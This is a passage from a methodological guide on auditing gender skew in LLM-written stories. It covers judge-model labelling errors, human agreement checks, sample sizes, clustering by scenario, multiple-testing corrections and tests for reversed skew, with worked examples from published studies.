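The relationship types differ by only four points, while the settings differ by 40. Someone who audited only couples planning a move and managers with employees would have found gaps of −22 and +22, and would probably have attributed the whole 44-point difference to the relationship type.

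GENRES is a partial real example, because Xu and Wang split its results by age as well as by relationship type. The lean towards female main characters largely holds under both splits, so it doesn't depend much on the scheme. The status gap changes direction between age groups, so a claim about status and relationship type would need to account for age.

A conclusion that passes one such test could still fail under another scheme. The plan should also specify the second scheme from the start, because an auditor who tries several and reports only the one that supports the conclusion has tested very little.

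## Labelling gender, status and tone in each category

An auditor calculates each category's gender gap from labels, and labels contain errors. If the software labels office stories more accurately than romances, the two categories can show different gaps even when the model treats men and women the same way in both.

### Linking gender to the right character

In the audit of the fiction app, the prompts supply the names, so the software only has to distinguish Emma from Noah. When a model invents characters, the auditor has to infer their gender from pronouns, titles, first names and words like "mother".

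Software can use a pronoun to label a character's gender only after linking the pronoun to that character, a step called coreference resolution. Shieh and colleagues quote a ChatGPT 4 story in which a star student, Charlie, mentors a struggling student, Ahmed. The only clue to Charlie's gender is the "his" in "Charlie's faith in his protégé", and the surrounding sentences use "he" and "his" for Ahmed. Software that linked this "his" to Ahmed would leave Charlie's gender unlabelled.

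To do the linking, the researchers trained ChatGPT 3.5 on 150 hand-labelled examples. On 4,600 test texts, 98.0% of the gender labels it assigned were correct, and it found 97.0% of those it should have found. Even these few errors can matter if they are concentrated in a few categories. Linking is harder in stories about two brothers, for instance, than in stories about a husband and wife. "He" could refer to either brother, but it can usually refer only to the husband in a couple.

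Chen and colleagues used first names instead, partly because a first-person narrator is "I" rather than "he" or "she". They ran each main character's name through a program that estimates how strongly it leans towards one gender, and left out only names scoring between 0.49 and 0.51. A name at 0.52 therefore counted as much as one at 0.99. If a model often names its programmers Alex or Jordan, this method will mislabel programmers more often than nurses.

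Labelling errors can also be more common for one gender. Finkley and colleagues checked their software against 200 hand-labelled animal stories. Every "masculine" label was right, but one in five "feminine" labels was wrong, because the story called the animal "it" or just repeated its name. If that rate held for all 513 stories they counted as feminine, the true number would be about 410. This would barely change the overall result, but only 8 of the 3,400 stories about bears were labelled feminine, and all 8 could be errors.

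### Characters without a gender

The masculine share is 41% of all the animal stories, or 95% of those in which the animal has a gender. Both figures are correct, but they can rank categories or models differently:

| Model | Masculine | Feminine | Signed gap, all stories | Masculine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | +63.4 points | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 62.7% | 1.7% | +61.0 points | 97% |
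| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | +37.4 points | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | +30.5 points | 90% |
| Mistral Medium | 27.9% | 0.2% | +27.7 points | 99% |
| OLMo 3 | 11.5% | 3.2% | +8.3 points | 78% |

Mistral Medium has the second-smallest gap over all stories because it left most animals ungendered. When it did assign a gender, its choices were the most lopsided. Only nine of its 4,200 animals were feminine, and all nine were cats.

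An auditor can publish the masculine, feminine and ungendered shares for every category so that readers can calculate two measures. The gap over all stories shows what a reader will come across, and the share among gendered characters shows how often the model picks each gender when it specifies one.

In stories about people, it is safer to count characters called "they" separately, because grouping them with "it" as neutral could hide non-binary characters. Finkley and colleagues used that grouping in the animal study, where it made almost no difference to the models' results. According to the University of Washington's summary of the study (2026), the models used "they" for a single animal only twice, compared with about 3% of the human responses.

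### Status scores that leave stories out

Xu and Wang's status score leaves out stories in which the judge model ranks neither character higher. This can change which category looks more skewed. Suppose the model ranks the woman higher in 15 of 100 stories about couples, the man higher in 5, and neither in 80. In 100 stories about managers and employees, it ranks the woman higher in 60 and the man in 40. The status gap, the man's percentage minus the woman's, is −50 points for couples and −20 for managers and employees, so couples look more skewed. Counting all 100 stories in each category gives gaps of −10 and −20, so managers and employees look more skewed.

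The question for the judge model also depends on the relationship type. For communal and market stories, the question is who is more likely to have higher social status. For equality stories, it is who is more likely to lead the pair, and for authority stories, it is who has higher authority in the relationship.

These questions can have different answers for the same two people. Suppose Emma is a lawyer and her client, Noah, owns a chain of hotels. Noah may well have the higher social status, but Emma runs the meeting and tells him what to sign. The story would score +1 if the question were about status and −1 if it were about leadership. A status gap of −10 in market stories is therefore a different finding from a gap of −10 in equality stories.

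An auditor can still compare two models within one relationship type, or compare communal with market stories, which share a question. Comparing all four types requires at least one question that makes sense in all of them. The fiction app audit uses "Who makes the deciding choice?" for this reason. The auditor can then add questions written for a single type.

### When judge models disagree

Even with the same question, the answer depends on which judge model reads the story. These are the results for GENRES under two of its three judge models, with the main-character correlations converted into shares:

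| Model that wrote the stories | Status gap, GLM-4-9B | Status gap, Mistral Small 24B | Women as main character, GLM-4-9B | Women as main character, Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | +2.95 | −3.51 | 55% | 66% |
| Phi-4 | −2.63 | −14.44 | 57% | 69% |
| Qwen 7B | +0.91 | −8.80 | 56% | 66% |
| Janus | −1.49 | −7.84 | 57% | 66% |
| Gemini | −3.92 | −21.76 | 58% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | −13.07 | −25.33 | 63% | 73% |

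For both Qwen models' stories, the two judge models disagree about which gender has the higher status. For Gemini's, they agree on the direction, but one judge's gap is more than five times the other's. Using the third judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, would also change the ranking. Qwen 3B would then have the largest absolute status gap of the six models, at 10.6 points, and GPT-4o's would be only 2.2.

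The main-character results are more robust, since women come out ahead for every model under both judge models. But the skew is strongest in communal stories when Mistral is the judge, and in equality and authority stories when Llama is.

This freedom to choose is risky in other fields too. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) used 18 models to label data for 37 social science tasks, then ran 2,361 realistic hypothesis tests on the labels. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real effect, some combination of model and prompt could make one appear. Accurate labelling and careful prompts didn't prevent this. An auditor should therefore name the judge model and fix its prompt in the written plan, before seeing any gaps.

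### How closely the labels match human readers

Comparing the judge model's labels with people's shows how far to trust them. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If a judge model and a person agree on 80% of stories, and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

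Xu and Wang compared judge models' labels with people's on 100 randomly chosen stories and found kappas between about 0.51 and 0.78. This is decent agreement overall, but they don't report it by relationship type. An even split would give only about 25 stories per type, too few to show whether the judge models are worse at labelling stories about couples than stories about managers.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a much newer judge model, did worse on the bedtime stories. Muthukumarana and colleagues had it compare the same 50 pairs of stories as their three human reviewers, on the same five-point scale. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less than large disagreements. The model's kappas with the reviewers ranged from 0.18 to 0.36 on agency, communion, ability and family. Rating a whole story on a scale is probably harder than picking one of two characters,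 so the figures don't show that GPT-6 Astra is a worse judge than the older models.

The human reviewers agreed well, scoring 0.76 to 0.80 on a similar measure, so vague questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But all three were native Sinhala speakers aged 18 to 25 with engineering backgrounds, so they may have shared ways of reading a story that parents elsewhere wouldn't.

Word counts matched the reviewers' impressions much better for communion than for agency, and the match was even weaker for family (a correlation of 0.12) and ability (0.04) than for agency. So a breakdown of communion words by storyteller probably reflects, to some extent, how warm the stories feel, but a breakdown of ability words may not reflect at all how capable the characters seem.

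### Tone and rare words

Tone labels have a similar weakness. The classifier behind GENRES's positive-sentence measure was trained on film reviews, and it correctly labels 91.3% of test sentences from the same source. But sentences in stories often describe events rather than opinions. "Emma fired the supplier" might count as negative even if firing the supplier saves the company, and such sentences are more likely in workplace stories than in romances.

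Xu and Wang's name swap had little effect on the average gap in positive sentences, but the direction of the gap did not match in about 17% of individual stories. They treat the tone measures only as supporting evidence.

Word lists also fail when the listed words rarely occur. Muthukumarana and colleagues report 112% more career words in stories for sons than in stories for daughters, but this figure comes from only 320 matches in 62,711 stories, roughly 220 for sons and 100 for daughters. The difference is one extra career word per 270 or so stories for sons. Three of the models used no listed career words.

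The direction of the skew may well be real, but the data can't support a breakdown. Spread evenly, 320 matches would give about 27 for each of the 12 storytellers and nine for each of the 35 countries. The career list has only eight words, so it can't cover every job that might appear in a bedtime story. Counting matches in a small pilot batch would reveal the problem before anyone generated the full set.

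### How uneven errors distort a breakdown

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out how a judge model's two error rates change the share it reports. The same algebra works for a signed gap. Suppose every story has one leader, and the judge model correctly labels a share $a_m$ of the male leaders and $a_f$ of the female leaders. Then

$$\text{reported gap}=(a_m+a_f-1)\times\text{true gap}+(a_m-a_f)$$

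The first term shrinks the true gap, and the second pushes the result towards whichever gender the judge model recognises more easily. Here are four invented cases:

| Stories | True gap | $a_m$ | $a_f$ | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and employees | −40 | 95% | 95% | −36 |
| Couples | −40 | 70% | 70% | −16 |
| Couples | 0 | 90% | 70% | +20 |
| Couples | −30 | 90% | 70% | +2 |

In the top two rows, women lead equally often in both kinds of story. But the judge model makes more mistakes about couples, because leadership is harder to spot between partners than between a manager and an employee. These mistakes create a false 20-point difference.

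In the bottom two rows, the judge model misses female leaders more often than male ones, perhaps because it labels a wife's suggestions as support. This error creates a gap of +20 where there is none and makes a real gap of −30 look like near-perfect balance.

Accuracy does vary between categories in practice. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge model labelling hate speech matched human labels 86.4% of the time overall. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.915 for texts about men but 0.771 for texts about non-binary people and 0.754 for texts about Asian people. (Part of this could reflect how common hate speech was in each group, since F1 depends on that too.)

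A model's error rate won't necessarily differ between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) ran 21 tests on three datasets and found no reliable differences between demographic groups after correcting for the number of tests. But those were groups of people giving their opinions, so the result doesn't directly apply to kinds of story.

If the auditor knows the two accuracies, reversing the formula recovers the true gap. For the top two rows, −36 / 0.90 and −16 / 0.40 both give −40. But the correction has to use each category's own accuracies. Using the average accuracy of 82.5% for both categories would give corrected gaps of −36 / 0.65 ≈ −55 and −16 / 0.65 ≈ −25, increasing the false difference between the categories from 20 points to about 31.

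Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this when comparing two models' answers to exam questions. The judge model, Mistral Large, was far better at marking biology answers from Qwen 2.5 than from Gemma 3. It scored 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma on the scale of $a_m+a_f-1$, where zero is no better than guessing. In the case study, using the same correction for both models could make the better one look worse with high confidence.

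Separate corrections are noisy when accuracy is low. Dividing the reported gap by 0.40 multiplies its standard error by 2.5, and uncertainty about the accuracies adds more error, so improving the labels is usually better than correcting for their errors.

### A checking procedure

For the fiction app, the publisher's staff could draw 50 stories at random from each of the four relationship types. Two people would label all 200 without seeing the judge model's answers, then discuss the stories they disagreed on. For each type, the report would give the model's accuracy separately for stories where the man makes the deciding choice, where the woman does, and where nobody clearly does.

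Fifty stories are enough to tell an accuracy of 95% from one of 70%, but not 90% from 85%. More precise corrections require more human labels. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge model is right on 90% of one kind of answer and 70% of the other, and estimating a single share to within about 5 percentage points takes about 200 labelled items. The publisher could spend most of its labelling budget on couples and superiors with subordinates, since those form its main comparison.

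If the judge model does badly on one type, the staff should reread its mistakes, then rewrite the question or replace the model. They then need to test the change on a fresh sample, because a question adjusted to fit 50 stories will look better on those 50 than on others.

A second judge model, preferably from another company, should also label every story, and the report can show the breakdown under both. If couples and superior-subordinate pairs differ under only one judge's labels, the human labels for those types can help decide which judge to trust. Agreement between the judges is reassuring but not conclusive, because both may have learned to miss the same quiet female leaders.

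The staff can also swap the genders in the finished stories, as Xu and Wang did, and have the judge model label them again. If the model labelled Emma as the character who made the deciding choice, it should give the same label to Noah, the renamed character in the swapped version. The published GENRES checks don't cover the judge models' answers about status and main characters.

The swap also gives an estimate of the judge model's gender bias. For the couples with a true gap of −30, the measured gap was +2 in the original stories. Swapping makes the true gap +30, so the measured gap would be 0.60 × 30 + 20 = +38. Half the sum of the two measured gaps, +20, is the bias. Half the difference, (2 − 38) / 2 = −18, has the right direction, provided the judge model's errors depend only on the characters' gender. It is still smaller in size than the true gap, and the shortfall can only be measured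 with the human labels.

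## How many stories each category needs and when a difference is real

Even with accurate labels, the gender gaps in two categories can differ by chance. The auditor has to choose the number of stories before seeing any results, then work out which differences are too large to attribute to chance.

### Margins for a single category

Suppose each story has one leader, and men lead in a share $p$ of $n$ stories. The standard error of that share is

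$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The measured share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If an auditor repeated the audit many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true share. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions next to every score.

These are the margins for a share near 50%, for three sample sizes that occur in GENRES if each prompt yields one story:

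| Stories | Margin for men's share | Margin for the signed gap | What has this many prompts in GENRES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | ±5 points | ±10 points | Each of the four relationship types |
| 120 | ±9 points | ±18 points | Couples, close relatives and close friends |
| 20 | ±22 points | ±44 points | Each of the other 54 relationships |

The margin of error for the gap between men's and women's shares is twice the margin for the men's share alone, because raising the men's share from 50% to 55% widens the gap from 0 to 10 points. Halving either margin takes four times as many stories.

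Twenty stories can reveal only very large skews. Men would have to lead in at least 15 of the 20, or at most 5, for the result to differ significantly from an even split. That is a gap of at least 50 percentage points between men and women.

Ranking such small categories is even less informative. If a model chose every leader by coin toss, the most male-leaning and most female-leaning of 54 relationships would still typically be about 100 points apart. An auditor who published only those two could mistake chance for a large reversal in gender skew.

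### Comparing two categories

It is tempting to test each category separately and conclude that a skew exists in one but not in the other. Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher (2026), in *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, show what is wrong with this, using an invented trial of a blood pressure drug. The drug cut the risk of death by 27% in patients aged 50 or over and by 29% in younger ones. Only the older group's result was statistically significant, because that group had 500 patients and the younger group had 260. A direct comparison of the two effects gave a p-value of 0.89. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there is no real one.)

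To compare the gaps for two categories of stories directly, we divide the difference between them by its standard error, $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard errors of the two gaps. Suppose couples have a gap of −12 points with a standard error of 5, and teammates have a gap of −10 with a standard error of 8. Only the couples' gap is significantly different from zero, but the two gaps differ by just 2 points with a standard error of 9.4, so there is no evidence that couples and teammates differ.

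The chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size is its power. To detect a difference $\delta$ between two shares with 80% power, at the usual 5% threshold, each category needs about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

stories. For shares near 50% that differ by 10 points, this comes to $7.84\times0.5/0.01$, or about 390 stories in each category. But a 10-point difference in shares is a 20-point difference in signed gaps. Detecting a 10-point difference in signed gaps takes about 1,570 stories in each category.

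Comparisons between two models need fewer stories if both models write about the same scenarios. The auditor subtracts one model's score from the other's within each scenario and averages the differences, so any skew that a scenario causes in both models cancels out. By Miller's formula, this halves the variance if the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula gives a half.) Stories about couples and stories about managers can't share scenarios as easily, so comparisons between relationship types usually don't get this reduction in variance.

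### Why new scenarios beat more stories

All these figures assume independent stories. Twenty stories about the same couple arguing over the same move are not independent, because something in the scenario may nudge the model towards one gender every time. Clustering of this kind increases the variance by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)r$$

where $m$ is the number of stories per scenario and $r$ is the correlation between stories from the same scenario. Dividing the number of stories by this factor gives the number of independent stories that would carry as much information. With $r=0.3$, it works out like this:

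| Scenarios | Stories per scenario | Total stories | Equivalent independent stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1 | 72 | 72 |
| 72 | 5 | 360 | 164 |
| 72 | 50 | 3,600 | 229 |
| 360 | 1 | 360 | 360 |

Going from 5 to 50 stories per scenario requires another 3,240 stories but adds the equivalent of only 65 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of stories from 72 scenarios would be equivalent to only 72 / 0.3 = 240 independent stories. Spreading the original 360 stories over 360 scenarios would provide more information than that.

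The value of 0.3 is a guess for stories, but a plausible one. Miller measured the effect of clustering with Anthropic's models on MGSM, which asks the same math problems in several languages. Allowing for clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. With ten versions of each problem, this implies a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error tripled.

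Sampling the same scenario repeatedly reduces variance only up to a point, even when the scenario is not unusual. In an example from Miller, each question has its own chance of a correct answer, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Asking every question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions were chosen for the test.

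Lowering the model's temperature, which makes its output less random, doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a model makes the manager a man in 60% of stories from one scenario. At temperature zero it might do so every time, which would raise that scenario's gap from +20 to +100. The results would be more consistent, but they wouldn't show how the model behaves at the settings people use.

The plan for the fiction app has a serious weakness because the 160 open stories for each relationship type come from only eight scenarios, with 20 stories each. If $r$ is 0.3, the factor is 6.7, and the 160 stories give only as much information as 24 independent ones. The margin for the signed gap is then ±40 points, instead of the ±15 for 160 independent stories. If the publisher wrote 80 scenarios per type and generated two stories from each, one for each name order, the 160 stories would be equivalent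 to 123 independent ones and the margin would be ±18.

An auditor needs to guess $r$ only for planning. Once the stories exist, if every scenario has the same number of them, the auditor can average the gap within each scenario and treat each average as one observation. The standard error calculated from these averages already accounts for clustering. With only eight scenarios, though, that standard error would be rather unreliable, which is another reason to write more scenarios.

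### False alarms

Suppose an auditor tests each of the 57 relationships in GENRES for a skew at the 5% threshold, and the model has no skew. On average, 57 × 0.05 = 2.85 of the tests will still come out significant. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{57}$, or about 95%.

That second figure is correct only if the tests are independent. *Robustness of testing procedures for confirmatory subpopulation analyses* describes a correction built on the same formula as exact for independent tests and too strict for tests that tend to err together. The expected number of false alarms is 2.85 either way, but if errors tend to cluster, more audits will have none and some will have many.

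The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's correction gives the same protection and misses slightly fewer real differences. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. The auditor stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts that result and all later ones as not significant. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent.

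The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The auditor compares the p-value in position $i$ of the sorted list with $0.05\times i/m$, finds the last one at or below its threshold, and reports it along with all the smaller ones. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependent ones.

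Here are six invented p-values, one for each of six relationships:

| p-value | Threshold under Holm | Threshold under Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.011 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.020 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.610 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, the auditor would report five skews. Holm's correction leaves one and Benjamini–Hochberg leaves four.

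Both corrections miss real skews. Suppose men lead in 60% of the stories about one relationship, and the auditor has 120 independent stories. A single test at the 5% threshold will detect this skew about 59% of the time. If the test is one of 57 and has to pass the strictest threshold, 0.05/57, it will detect the skew only about 12% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time at that threshold, the auditor would need about 2.2 times as many stories as for a single test at 5%.

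Benjamini–Hochberg is much less strict than Holm when many relationships are skewed, because each real finding relaxes the threshold for the next. When only one is skewed, both methods start from the same strict threshold and differ little. It makes sense to use Holm for claims that an auditor will publish as established, and Benjamini–Hochberg to list relationships to retest with new stories, since a false positive there wastes only a little effort.

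The correction has to cover every comparison the auditor made, including those left out of the report. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper about a software library for such tests, applies this to a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons, although the interesting ones are the eight between neighbours. After Holm's correction for all 36, three of the eight neighbouring pairs were no longer distinguishable, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were 0.8 points apart. Each of the three would have had a p-value of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 if tested alone.

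The best protection against false positives is to make fewer comparisons. The fiction app's plan has one main comparison, between couples and superior-subordinate pairs, which needs no correction. In medicine, too, *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives more weight to a significant subgroup difference when it comes from a few analyses defined in advance.

### Testing whether the categories differ at all

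With four relationship types, the auditor can replace the six pairwise comparisons with one test of whether the gaps differ anywhere. Cochran's Q compares each category's gap $d_k$ with the average gap $\bar d$, which gives more weight to the more precise categories:

$$Q=\sum_k\frac{(d_k-\bar d)^2}{s_k^2}$$

Here $s_k$ is the standard error of category $k$. If all $K$ categories have the same true gap, $Q$ averages about $K-1$ and follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. For four categories, the 5% threshold is 7.81.

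The auditor can also split $Q$ into a part between groups of categories and a part within them. In another invented example, Godolphin and colleagues combine ten trials of a drug, with a total $Q$ of 18.23. Differences within the low-dose and high-dose groups account for 4.63 of this, and the difference between the two groups accounts for 13.60 (p = 0.0002), so dose appears to explain most of the variation.

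This gives a formal way to choose between two schemes for sorting stories. In the earlier invented results for the fiction app, the gaps were +18 for couples at work, −22 for couples outside work, +22 for superiors and subordinates at work, and −18 for those outside work. With 80 independent stories in each category, each gap has a standard error of 11.2 points, and the total $Q$ is 12.9. Differences between relationship types account for 0.1 of that total (p = 0.72), while differences between settings account for 12.8 (p = 0.0004), so the skew varies with the setting rather than the relationship type.

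Tests of this kind have low power, so a $Q$ below the threshold is weak evidence that the categories are alike. For that reason, some researchers use a significance threshold of 10% instead of 5%. Godolphin and colleagues say this choice should be agreed in advance. When the test shows no significant difference, they advise relying on the overall average rather than interpreting individual categories.

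### Testing whether the direction reverses

A large $Q$ shows that the gaps differ, but they could still all have the same sign. Medical statisticians call a difference in size a quantitative interaction and a difference in sign a qualitative one. Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for the second kind in 1985. It adds up the evidence for positive gaps and for negative gaps separately, and takes the smaller total:

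$$G=\min\left(\sum_{d_k>0}\frac{d_k^2}{s_k^2},\ \sum_{d_k<0}\frac{d_k^2}{s_k^2}\right)$$

$G$ is large only when there is good evidence that some categories lean towards women and others lean towards men. If one category leans strongly towards women and the others lean towards men by amounts that chance could produce, $G$ stays small. For four categories, the 5% threshold is 5.43, which follows from the p-value formula in *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual for the statistics program SAS.

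Researchers usually test for any difference first, and test for a reversal only if the first test is significant. *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) describes a trial in which the two tests gave different results. Surgeons operated on about 1,000 patients with brain aneurysms and cooled half of them during the operation. Among men, 69% of the cooled patients had a good outcome, compared with 57% of the others. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. The effects differed significantly between men and women (p = 0.03), but the tests for a reversal gave p-values above 0.20. The trial therefore provided decent evidence that cooling worked better for men, but very little that it harmed women.

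Using their own method, Bayman and colleagues estimated a 64% probability of a reversal, up from 16% before taking the data into account. But the probability of a reversal large enough to matter to patients, at least 10 points in each direction, was practically zero. Auditors could likewise decide beforehand how large a gap would matter to readers.

However, failing to find a reversal is only weak evidence that there is none, because the Gail–Simon test often misses real ones. In *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996) consider a trial in ten hospitals that is large enough to detect the average effect 80% of the time. If the treatment harms patients in two hospitals by as much as it helps on average, the test detects the reversal at most 35% of the time. In their simulations, the test did best when effects were large in both directions, and had poor power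 when there was a large effect in one direction and many small ones in the other. Phi-4's stories look more like the second case, with one large gap and three smaller ones in the opposite direction.

### The Phi-4 row as a worked example

Phi-4's gaps in positive sentences were −5.36 points in communal stories, +2.76 in equality stories, +1.36 in market stories and +1.20 in authority stories. Xu and Wang don't report standard errors for these gaps, so the calculation that follows is an illustration, not a result of their study.

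Their experiment with same-gender pairs allows a rough estimate of the standard error. In its mixed-gender pairs, the man's and woman's shares of positive sentences differed by an average of 25.6 points per story, ignoring which was higher. If the signed differences follow a bell curve centred near zero, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times that average, or 32 points. Dividing by $\sqrt{360}$ gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for each relationship type.

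With that figure, $Q$ is 13.9 (p = 0.003), so the four gaps appear to differ. The three positive gaps give a Gail–Simon statistic of 3.8, below the 5.43 threshold (p = 0.11). The communal gap is more than three standard errors from zero, but men's apparent lead in the other three types could be chance.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions behind the standard error:

| Assumption | Standard error | Q | Reversal statistic |
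|---|---|---|---|
| 360 independent stories per type | 1.7 points | 13.9 (p = 0.003) | 3.8 (p = 0.11) |
| The same stories, with r = 0.3 and five per scenario | 2.5 points | 6.3 (p = 0.10) | 1.7 (p = 0.31) |
| 360 independent stories, as variable as possible | 2.7 points | 5.6 (p = 0.13) | 1.5 (p = 0.34) |
| 1,440 stories per type, with r = 0.3 and 20 per scenario | 2.2 points | 8.3 (p = 0.04) | 2.3 (p = 0.23) |

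The third row matters because the 25.6-point figure comes from four models pooled, on equality and market scenarios only. Extreme differences are also more common in Phi-4's stories than they would be in a bell curve, because Phi-4 writes so few sentences with a named subject. If every story had a difference of either 0 or 100, the standard deviation could be as high as 51 points.

The last row is there because the number of stories is uncertain. For the smaller Qwen model, Xu and Wang report a correlation of 0.014 between gender and having both strengths and flaws, with a p-value of 0.134. These figures imply that the calculation included about 11,500 characters. That count could come from four stories for each of the 1,440 prompts, or from one story per prompt labelled four times, in which case the extra labels add almost no information about the model.

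This row was chosen as the example because its pattern is striking, so its p-value of 0.003 should be corrected for that selection. A Bonferroni correction raises it to about 0.02 if we count the six models, and to about 0.15 if we count all six models on all eight metrics.

So Phi-4's row justifies another test, but it isn't enough to show that the model favours women in one kind of relationship and men in the others. The near-zero average may hide a real communal skew. A clean test of that would use new scenarios and new stories from Phi-4, with the communal gap as the only planned comparison. Establishing the reversal would take more evidence. If the gaps stayed exactly the same size, the Gail–Simon statistic would reach its threshold at about 510 independent stories per type, or about 1,130 if each scenario produced five stories with $r=0.3$.

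### How far apart the categories really are

Besides asking whether the categories differ, an auditor may want to know by how much. The obvious answer, the spread of the observed gaps, is too large on average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove this for several common measures of how much a system's performance varies between groups. For the variance, the excess has a simple form:

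$$\text{expected observed variance}=\text{true variance}+\text{average sampling variance}$$

In one simulation, a classifier is right 80% of the time for every one of 100 groups, with 50 people in each. The true spread is zero, but the observed accuracies would have a standard deviation of almost 6 points. Sampling noise also inflates measures like the difference between the best and worst group. Fine breakdowns therefore look more unequal than coarse ones, since smaller groups have noisier scores.

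The remedy is to subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance, and to report zero if the answer is negative. For Phi-4, the observed variance of the four gaps is 13.2 and the sampling variance is 1.69² ≈ 2.9. That leaves 10.3, or a spread of about 3.2 points. Applying the same standard error to all six models gives:

| Model | Q | p-value | Observed spread | Corrected spread |
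|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 13.9 | 0.003 | 3.6 points | 3.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 | 0.21 | 2.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Qwen 7B | 3.2 | 0.36 | 1.7 points | 0.4 points |
| Qwen 3B | 2.6 | 0.45 | 1.6 points | 0 |
| Gemini | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.8 points | 0 |
| Janus | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.6 points | 0 |

Janus has no spread left after allowing for chance, so nothing suggests that its near-zero average hides differences between relationship types. GPT-4o's gaps differ by up to 4.9 points, but chance could plausibly produce that even if every relationship type had the same true gap of about −4. However, the 25.6-point figure comes from other models, and GPT-4o's scores may be steadier because its lists of sentences are longer. If its standard error were about 1.3 points, its $Q$ would be significant.

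A corrected spread is uncertain, especially with only four categories. A common way to put an interval around it is the bootstrap, which recalculates the figure many times on random resamples of the data. Here the bootstrap gives badly wrong intervals, because resampling adds more noise that the correction doesn't remove. In simulations by Lum and colleagues with no true differences, none of the 95% intervals for the corrected variance contained the true value. When they subtracted the noise twice, once for the original sample and once for the resampling, between 93% and 99.7% of the intervals contained it across their four scenarios.

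The double correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict who earns over $50,000 a year and compared how often it recognised high earners of different races and ages. The ordinary intervals showed clear disparities by both race and age, but the corrected intervals included zero. Some of the groups were tiny, with the oldest making up 0.1% of the test data. The corrected spread is also useful for partial pooling, which uses an estimate of how much categories really vary to set how much the data from one category affects the estimate for another.

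### Small shifts that labels miss

An auditor can gain statistical power by recording more about each story, as well as by adding stories. If a judge model only labels whether Emma or Noah leads, a scene that Emma barely leads counts the same as one in which Noah never speaks.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured how much such rounding can hide in *Compared to What?*, using classification questions rather than stories. They changed one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and compared the effect with that of a harmless paraphrase of similar length. One of their measures, the flip rate, counts how often the model's answer changes. Others compare the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, prompt by prompt. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still "yes", so only the per-prompt measures detect the shift.

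In simulations with effects of known size, the per-prompt measures were far better than the flip rate at detecting moderate effects. The flip rate loses information because it turns each probability into a yes or no before averaging. Averaging itself doesn't explain the difference, since the per-prompt measures are averages too.

Yang and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B short professional biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words and asked again. Making a biography female consistently lowered the odds of "professor", by about 40%. But the model usually gave one answer such a high probability that the shift rarely changed it. The swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

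Even with the finer measures, not every change counts as a bias. Yang and colleagues used 100 medical cases to run 120 tests of whether changes in gender or writing style affected two Llama models' advice more than a paraphrase did. Only five tests were significant after correction, and all five concerned colourful language rather than gender.

These measures need the model's probabilities for a short list of answers, which don't exist for a 500-word story. The closest equivalent for fiction is a graded measure for each story, such as the number of decisions each character makes. An auditor with an open judge model could also record the probability it gives to "Emma" and "Noah", although that partly measures the judge's confidence. Either way, the auditor would still need many scenarios and would compare stories within each one.

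## Estimating skew in small categories

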